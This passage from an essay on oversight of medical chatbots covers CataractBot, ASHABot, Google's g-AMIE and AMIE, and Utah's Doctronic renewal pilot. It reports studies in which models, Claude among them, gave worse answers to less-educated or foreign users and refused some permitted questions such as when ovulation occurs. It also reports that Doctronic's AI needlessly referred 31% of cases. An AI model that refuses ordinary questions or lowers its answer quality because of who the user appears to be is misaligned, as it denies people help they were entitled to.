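| Questions the experts resolved | 1,648 (92%) | 19 (7%) |
| Average time to a verdict or answer | 2 hours 40 minutes | 59 hours |

ASHABot's nurses had to write answers, a task that took CataractBot's surgeons 52 seconds per answer. At that speed, the nurses' 788 replies would have taken over 11 hours, or about 36 minutes for each answer that reached an ASHA. ASHABot's design was meant to save expert time, but it may have used about as much as reviewing every answer did at the hospital.

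Most of that waste came from the voting, not from referring only unanswered questions. One qualified person writing at the surgeons' speed could have answered all 264 questions in under four hours. The hospital also had advantages that villages lack. Its reviewers were specialists answering their own patients' questions about a single operation, and they usually only had to tap "Yes".

### Worse answers for people with less schooling or English

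Expert review matters more if the chatbot makes more mistakes with the people least able to notice them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested for this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, using 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Before each question, they gave the model a short biography of an invented user, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country.

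Claude Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography. In one comparison, its score fell to 91.7% when the biography described an American with little education, and to 69.3% when it described an otherwise similar Iranian. GPT-4's scores on the same questions stayed between 95.4% and 96.2%. But in the main experiment, all three models did significantly worse on the questions about misconceptions for less educated users.

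Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell one of them when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, which an ASHA might well need to know, although it answered the same question for other users.

The invented biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by describing their village and their poor schooling. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can pick up such details. The experiment used models from 2024, and the gap may be different in current ones. The gap also varied between models, and Llama 3 did slightly better on misconceptions for some of the less educated users than with no biography.

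A patient's writing style can affect a model's accuracy even when the model isn't given a biography of the patient. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of medical cases to sound more emotional or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Doctors and five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more often than individual doctors did. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient wrote in an emotional or colloquial style.

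A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues separately examined the cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. Doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the rewritten versions, while the models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or language style changed.

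The models in Gourabathina and colleagues' study mostly erred by recommending unnecessary care, which is safer than recommending too little but expensive for someone who loses a day's wages to reach a clinic. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and none of the changes were spelling mistakes, so the study does not show how models handle messages from people who struggle to write.

In the CataractBot pilot, users with limited literacy sent 65 badly formed questions, and the chatbot answered 45 of them appropriately. In the larger deployment, the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 19% of questions in Indian languages and 27% of spoken ones, compared with about 13% overall. Many of these failures came from transcription and translation. Users can at least see this kind of failure, but the people for whom the hospital added speech and local languages had to wait for a human more often.

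Doctors who review one answer at a time could easily miss such a pattern. Each "I don't know" seems to come from an ordinary gap in the documents, and a doctor cannot see how the chatbot would have answered the same question from a graduate writing in English. Finding the pattern requires comparing results by language, education and type of message.

### Approval, use and health

Neither study measured whether anyone's health improved. For CataractBot, Sachdeva and colleagues measured use, waiting times and experts' approval of the answers. For ASHABot, Ramjee and colleagues used logs, interviews and a poll attached to a fifth of the answers. In 95.7% of poll responses, users called the answer helpful.

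In a more recent study in urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants read pairs of invented conversations about three diseases. One chatbot followed medical guidelines and the other gave the advice people expected. The study examined how participants interpreted the advice and which chatbot they preferred. The findings are relevant to whether patients will accept correct advice, but participants were comparing transcripts rather than deciding on their own treatment.

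ASHABot affected real decisions. Two women in one village were reluctant to have a contraceptive injection because they had heard that it caused permanent infertility. Their ASHA showed them the chatbot's answer, which was that the injection could cause temporary irregular periods but not infertility. Both women came for the injection the next morning. The women were lay users too, relying on an ASHA who relied on the chatbot, and no nurse had checked the answer. A trial that followed women like them could record whether they understood the side effects and were still satisfied with their choice months later.

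## Google's AMIE: a doctor approves the advice before the patient sees it

A CataractBot patient could act on a wrong answer for hours before a doctor corrected it. Google's researchers have tested a design that withholds the advice until a doctor approves it. It uses AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental chatbot that questions patients and works out what may be wrong with them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this version g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE", in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. In their trial, they also measured whether the doctors' changes improved the advice.

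### How a case reaches the doctor

The patient types to a dialogue agent, a language model built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with its own instructions. The agent asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions meant to tell them apart. It then summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will review the case.

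A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, this agent rewrites it, trying up to three times. The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give advice, but a model trained to be helpful may still give it if a worried patient presses for it.

After the conversation, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record in four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). The agent writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses them to write the other two, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

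The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen that the researchers designed with ten physicians. The doctor can edit the note and message, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. As with CataractBot, the doctor doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

### Where questions end and advice begins

Vedadi and colleagues define individualised medical advice as either a specific diagnosis based on an interpretation of the patient's symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change.

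Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations by whether they fit this definition, and their agreement was only 80%. The model behind the second agent classified 96% of turns correctly when tested against the labels of the two students who agreed most. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so if the errors were independent, the model would misjudge at least one turn in about 41% of conversations. Some of those errors would be false alarms, and others would matter only if the dialogue agent had ignored its own instructions.

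Some cases from the trial were borderline. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. Others were clear violations, as when a human doctor working under the same rule told a pregnant patient with epilepsy, "i will order blood work".

The rule can also delay advice that a patient needs quickly. In one conversation, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. Near the end, when g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the upper gut. g-AMIE replied that this "can be a sign of something significant", but it declined to discuss causes and told her to expect instructions by email. A nurse on the phone would probably have told her when to go to hospital. Under the definition, that advice is a tailored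 recommendation, so it had to wait for the doctor, who added it to the message.

Under this system, the man with specks in his eye would not have received the chatbot's false reassurance. But he might have spent the day waiting for an email when he should have been seeing an eye doctor. Nobody in the trial was really ill, so the trial does not show how much harm such delays would do.

### The AI against clinicians under the same rule

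Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They acted out each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a primary care doctor who had about five years' experience or less. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians worked by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

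| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Items in the model plan covered | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing doctor | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
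| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An AI rater scored the diagnoses and plans against each scenario's answer key. The rater ran on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE, which could have biased it towards g-AMIE's wording, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans. Every group's plans covered less than 40% of the items in the answer key's plans, so a plan could omit much of the recommended care even when the diagnosis was right.

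Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the study as a contest between g-AMIE and ordinary clinicians. The clinicians had no training in text consultations or in withholding their conclusions from patients. Medical students often learn to test possible diagnoses as they ask questions, and doctors normally tell patients what they think. A language model can follow an unusual written instruction much more easily. The results are better evidence that g-AMIE can do this job than that it would outperform a nurse practitioner in a clinic.

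Doctors reviewed a g-AMIE case in about 60% of the time that doctors in an earlier study took for a full text consultation. A doctor with time for 30 such consultations could review about 50 cases. The saving is useful but not dramatic, and it could be smaller in practice because talking to a patient may be quicker than typing. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

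### Edits that did not reliably help

The reviewing doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's plan in half the cases, but no such reason to edit the message in 55% of cases. Common edits included adding tests, advising more urgent care and shortening the text.

Independent doctors rated the diagnoses before and after these edits. Based on the published percentages, the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits to the clinicians' notes improved the diagnoses more often, in 10 cases for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 for the early-career doctors. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to make the recommended tests worse and the follow-up better. Overall, the edits did not significantly improve g-AMIE's diagnoses or plans.

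This pattern fits the earlier arithmetic about when checking beats deference. If an experienced doctor would reach the right diagnosis from the same transcript 70% of the time, and the AI is right 81.7% of the time, the doctor's review improves on approving every diagnosis only if he rejects wrong ones at more than 1.9 times the rate at which he rejects right ones. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean. The best drafts may have owed their ratings partly to luck, and those ratings would tend to fall the second time whatever the doctor did.

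Reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but the independent doctors considered only 30 of the 60 decisions appropriate. In 26 cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, which could mean missing an error or changing something that was fine.

The raters' opinions are not conclusive, because reviewers edited for several readers, including patients, other doctors and billing departments, while the raters may have had only one of these in mind. Doctors' usual standards for a good note, such as brevity, may also be poorly suited to AI-written notes. With 60 cases, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from review. Still, anyone who wants to use a doctor's approval as the main safeguard would hope for a benefit large enough to detect in a trial this small.

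### Errors that doctors caught and missed

Reviewers seem to have been good at correcting false statements. Vedadi and colleagues found that they consistently corrected made-up or misremembered details, which occurred at a rate of 12.5% in g-AMIE's notes, 14.3% in those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% in those of the early-career doctors. In one potentially serious error, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then argued that the absence of such pain made an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

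Omissions were harder to eliminate, and the raters often found treatments and tests missing from the plans. In all three groups, plans seldom recommended more urgent care than the patient needed, but several recommended less.

The woman with stomach pain received a good warning about when to go to hospital, but the plan had another gap. She had told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed. The plan advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not tell her to avoid ibuprofen. The reviewing doctor had the transcript on the same screen but missed this omission, and approved the message with the hospital warning added.

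In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They also wanted more options than sending a message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, expect trained reviewers to do better and regard their findings as a lower bound. Training could well help, but these doctors knew they were in a study and were told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, so they may have been more careful than a doctor who approves dozens of messages on a normal workday.

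### AMIE with real patients

The clinic trial of a Google chatbot mentioned earlier tested AMIE with a different safeguard. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on 100 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. Ninety-eight of them kept the appointment. AMIE itself told patients what their diagnosis might be, presenting the possibilities as something to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen and spoke to the patient straight afterwards to correct any errors.

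The physicians could stop a chat for any of four reasons, including possible clinical harm, but never had to. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians made remarks to patients in three cases. In one they checked for an emergency, in another they explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News, describing the version published in The Lancet in October, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

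AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but its first choice was right in only 55. Doctors who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated them about as appropriate and safe as the clinic staff's, but less practical and cost-effective. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. The results are reassuring for the patients in the study, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare dangerous error.

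Live supervision also needs one doctor for the whole conversation and another for the appointment, so it hardly saves doctors' time. But it let the supervisor question the patient immediately, which the reviewers in Vedadi and colleagues' trial could not do.

A larger study is under way with Included Health, a US company that provides care online, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes it as a test in real practice. Randomisation should allow researchers to compare outcomes with and without the AI, which the Boston study could not do.

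Other recent studies focus more on extending what AMIE can do than on testing who should check its advice. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's plans over several simulated visits were no worse than those of primary care doctors. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, introduces a version for video calls, also tested in simulation.

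K Health runs one of the services closest to g-AMIE that patients can already use. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a clinician must review the case before prescribing anything. Unlike g-AMIE's reviewers, K Health's clinicians also talk to the patient, so they can ask about anything the chatbot missed. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, answers patients directly. A doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, which makes the short wait for a doctor's review less dangerous.

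### What the doctor can vouch for

Vedadi and colleagues write that the overseeing doctor "retains accountability of the clinical decision". The trial shows that a doctor can make the final decision in every case, but it does not test accountability in any stronger sense, because no patient could be harmed and no doctor could face a complaint. A doctor can also be accountable for a decision without having enough information to make it well.

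A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether the note matches what the patient typed. With medical training, the reviewer can also judge whether the diagnosis follows from the symptoms and whether the plan suits the diagnosis. A lay user could not make these checks. But the reviewer cannot examine the patient, hear them breathe, or tell whether they misunderstood a question. Several reviewers said they would always need to verify certain warning signs and examination findings themselves.

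Questions that g-AMIE fails to ask are a particular problem. It covered 64% of the warning signs on the scenarios' lists. A good clinician would not ask about all of them either, but a clinician in the room can easily ask one more question, while g-AMIE's reviewer has to request a new consultation. If a note is long and thorough, the reviewer may also assume that a symptom it doesn't mention was absent, even though g-AMIE may not have asked about it.

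The screen also shows the AI's diagnosis before the doctor has committed to one. Physicians in the dermatology experiment often abandoned right answers when an AI contradicted them, and g-AMIE's reviewers had not even recorded their own answers first. In the Boston study, supervisors warned that doctors might anchor on AMIE's suggestions, and 57% of the surveyed doctors who had been able to read the material thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since 75% found the material helpful.

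*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes an experiment that could be adapted to measure this influence. General cardiologists assessed real patients' data with or without AMIE's help, assigned at random, and specialists graded the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had helped with. A similar trial could give some reviewers only g-AMIE's transcript and others both the transcript and g-AMIE's note. If the second group repeated more of the AI's mistakes, the note would be saving time partly because reviewers were thinking less for themselves.

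### Less time for each case

Reviewing a case is attractive mainly because it takes less of a doctor's time than a consultation, so an employer has a reason to keep shortening reviews. To cover ten times as many patients by reviewing as by consulting, a doctor would have to finish each review in a tenth of the time a consultation takes. That is a sixth of the time the doctors in the trial spent per review.

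A hurried doctor would probably skip the transcript and read only the note, which is shorter and better organised. The doctor could then still spot a plan that didn't fit the note, but couldn't tell whether the note described the patient accurately. In the case of the overlooked abdominal pain, only the transcript would have revealed the mistake. The note would have looked consistent, because it gave the pain's supposed absence as the reason for doubting the gallbladder diagnosis.

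In 16 of 60 surveys, doctors in the Boston study reported having had no chance to review the transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because research staff had to transfer and email the files. Better software could fix much of that. But when a trainee saw the patient, the study sent the transcript to the trainee, not the senior doctor overseeing the plan. These patients still had an appointment where someone could question them. Under g-AMIE's design, the patient would have to wait until a doctor read the case, or a busy doctor might approve it unread.

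An employer could not detect this from approval rates, because a doctor who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves without reading. Tracking the time spent on each case would reveal the most rushed approvals. A better test would be to insert drafts with known errors, such as a symptom missing from the note or a dangerous medicine missing from the plan, and count how many errors the doctors correct before any message reaches a patient.

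## Utah's AI prescriptions: medical review that is reduced in stages

An AI system from the US company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah since January 2026, and the state has published a schedule for reducing doctors' review of these renewals. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the next stage, doctors review renewals afterwards, and in the final stage they review only a sample. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a programme that lets an AI legally take part in such decisions.

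Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more.

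### What the AI asks and what it cannot see

The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners, contraceptive pills and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Controlled substances and injections are excluded. The AI can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or change the treatment. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

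The patient first proves who they are and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks what pharmacies have dispensed. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health, and any lab tests the patient should have had.

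The AI must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the symptoms suggest that the drug is causing harm. It must also pass on any case that is complex or outside its guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point and can complain to the state. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. They are the only professionals who handle every renewal at every stage, but the agreement does not entitle them to a copy of the patient's answers.

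Much of this depends on what the patient knows. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a dispensing record leaves out, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a doctor's note stopping the drug. For example, kidney function matters for the diabetes drug metformin. Someone whose kidneys are failing may feel well and truthfully report no problems, and the AI would have no test result showing otherwise.

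The memorandum defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Busy clinics often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at each patient, and pharmacists in most states can give some refills without reaching the prescriber. The memorandum concedes, however, that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommends that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This keeps the service open to people who need it, but it lets lay users decide whether a doctor should see records they may be unable to interpret.

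### From every renewal to one in twenty

The table compares Doctronic's stages with those of a newer pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI writes prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

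Press accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would mean reviewing about 100 patients' renewals, not 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Dinsmore report that doctors must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Under that rule, the AI could then renew drugs in that class by itself. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so automating all of them would take at least 2,250 approvals.

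The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the stages could change. But the Utah Department of Commerce's April letter to the Medical Licensing Board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), matches the signed version. The plan requires clinicians to review each second-stage renewal "soon after" issue, but neither document sets a deadline. A late correction might not harm someone taking a vitamin, but a patient on a blood thinner who has just started ibuprofen could bleed before a clinician reviews the renewal.

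The agreement also sets no threshold for moving to the next stage. Doctronic must measure how often its doctors agree with the AI, but no particular rate allows or prevents the move. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" first, which leaves the decision to the Office. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) lists its price as starting at $4.99 a month. Nolla's period of full review is shorter than Doctronic's, even though its AI starts treatment without an earlier doctor's diagnosis. This is presumably because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, where a wrong choice will usually do less damage than a wrong heart drug.

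More pilots are likely to follow this pattern. Bruce (2026) also covers pilots by Legion and August AI in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah asks for the board's help with about 40 new proposals.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up yet. To find the highest rate that fits this record at 95% confidence, we look for the rate $p$ at which 250 clean cases in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

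$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/250} \approx 1.2\%$$

Even if the first stage produces no serious errors, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1.2% of renewals. For Nolla's 100 patients, the upper limit is about 3%. If there were also no serious errors among Doctronic's next 1,000 patients, its limit would fall to about 0.24%, but those patients would already have received their prescriptions by then.

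These limits apply to the average renewal, but some drugs are much riskier than others. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors may see only a few renewals of an uncommon drug. Three renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for that drug.

Experts prompted some changes by reading the drug list, without having to wait for an error to turn up among the first 250 patients. Clinicians had vetted the list for the state before launch and removed several drugs, but they left on flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns in public, and the memorandum of May 2026 proposed removing the drug. According to the state's slides, one drug has since come off the list. The memorandum also proposed that Doctronic ask patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill,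 and require recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor.

In the third stage, doctors could miss errors simply because they never open the case. If each renewal has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ renewals includes at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

With 1,000 renewals a month and an error rate of 0.5%, the AI would make about five errors a month. The table shows how likely doctors would be to find at least one of them.

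| Monthly sample | Chance of finding an error in a month | Same, if doctors recognise only half the errors they see | Time to a 95% chance of finding one, if doctors recognise them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50 renewals) | 22% | 12% | 12 months |
| 10% (100 renewals) | 39% | 22% | 6 months |

A 5% sample needs 12 months, during which the AI would make about 60 errors. The third column matters because the doctors who reviewed AMIE's cases often missed omissions even when they had the transcript.

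Random samples are much better at revealing a sudden breakdown. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 50 would include at least one error 92% of the time. Doctors could also find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on dangerous drugs. If the riskiest tenth of renewals contained most of the errors, reviewing that tenth would catch far more of them than reviewing a random tenth.

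Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation. This could cover the cases that doctors don't review. But a second model may miss what the first one missed, and it would still lack the patient's laboratory results.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the other 9%. They thought the AI was right to refer 69% of the cases it referred, and overly cautious with the other 31%.

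Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but gives no number. The pilot was still in its first stage, so the results probably cover no more than about 250 patients. If there were 250 cases, the 91% would be based on 180 renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate from the first doctor's 91%, because no second doctor looked for mistakes in the renewals that the first had approved. If two doctors each approved a random 91% of renewals without reading them, at least one would approve in 99% of cases. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that some cases lacked information that both doctors wanted.

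The results look less reassuring for patients who needed a doctor's attention. In 1,000 cases at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the first doctor would want more information in about 65 of them. The AI would pass the other 280 cases to a doctor, and doctors would agree that about 193 of those needed it. The AI would therefore let through 65 of the 258 cases that a doctor thought needed more than an automatic renewal, or about one in four. If the second doctor's approval is treated as final, the share falls to about one in ten. In the first stage, a doctor stopped these renewals, but in the second they would reach the pharmacy before anyone checked them.

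In its data sheet, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said the state was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the record from the first 250 patients would then describe an older, more cautious version of the system.

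### Why agreement is not a measure of harm

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the licensing board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI can safely work independently. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient did not know that their kidney function had fallen, the doctor could approve the AI's mistake, and the case would count as a success because the two agreed.

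The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and assessed decisions that the AI had already made. The College warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This can happen even to specialists, as it did to the dermatologists who gave up right answers after seeing CORA's wrong ones. A fairer test would have outside doctors decide from the patient's full medical record before seeing the AI's recommendation.

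In its slides, the state makes the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If doctors independently reviewing the same renewals disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with the AI, it would be unfair to blame the AI for every disagreement. But the published second reviews cover only renewals the first doctor hesitated over, so they cannot show how often two doctors would agree in general.

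Doctronic also used agreement as evidence before the pilot, when its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study is weak evidence about renewals because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

Measuring harm would require following patients after the renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes, but only those "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who feels dizzy may blame their age and never mention it. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, reported that neither the company nor the public had told the Office of any serious incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between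 its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. These results are mildly reassuring, but doctors were still approving every renewal, so they show little about what the AI would do without that review.

According to the same page, the Office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. Most of the evidence about patients' health will therefore arrive after doctors have begun to check less.

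At launch there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun one, and it also promises in its slides that a third party will validate Doctronic's data. Validation can confirm that the company counted correctly, but to learn whether patients were harmed, the evaluators would also need hospital and laboratory records, preferably compared with those of similar patients who renewed prescriptions through a clinic.

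### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy against the company. Doctronic must also protect the Office and the state's licensing division from claims arising from the pilot. The state can cancel the pilot at any time.

A doctor's name on the prescription is a weaker assurance of care than a patient might think. The licensing division has promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. The promise does not stop a patient from suing, but it removes one reason for the doctor to take care.

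Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but does not mention insurance. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal could have had to dispute those terms to recover more.

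In its May memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, arguing that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. The state's slides later listed updated terms that clarify liability. Wider legal questions include how a court would treat such disclaimers and whether federal device law applies.

A patient would also need to find out what had happened, but the agreement releases the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Although Doctronic must log each decision for review, the agreement does not give patients a right to see the log. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in a letter to the Office that patients harmed by such systems may struggle to get the records they need to work out who was at fault.

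### The dispute with the licensing board

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. At the board's March meeting, chair Alan Smith worried that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told the board that individual doctors could not opt out, because the choice was the patient's.

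On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that review, the board said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it.

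The state refused the next day, replying that doctors were approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot. It added that the board should have approved such a letter in a public meeting. The board did so on 21 May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The vote was unanimous and included two members who had not signed the letter.

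The state was right that suspension would have added little safety in April, when a doctor had to approve every renewal before it could reach a pharmacy. But that defence no longer holds once the second stage begins, and the board mainly argued that doctors should keep reassessing patients at each refill.

The two sides also disagree about who is qualified to decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. Clinicians had advised the state, but a clinician who gives advice before launch has less power than one who can halt the pilot. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians, researchers and a critic of the pilot, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello. Mello had argued in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)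 for thoughtful analysis of the pilot rather than outright dismissal. TechTarget reports that she also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a product that has already won acceptance.

The state's best argument for continuing is that doctors' review can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. Automatic renewal could help those who run out while waiting for an appointment, but many stop for reasons that faster renewal would not address. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and even that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

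The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients. It did not ask for the pilot to stop. Its demand is more practical than immediate suspension, because the Office can keep collecting evidence while doctors approve each renewal. However, every patient must still wait for a doctor, which is the delay the pilot was meant to remove.

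## Whom the law holds responsible when the user cannot check

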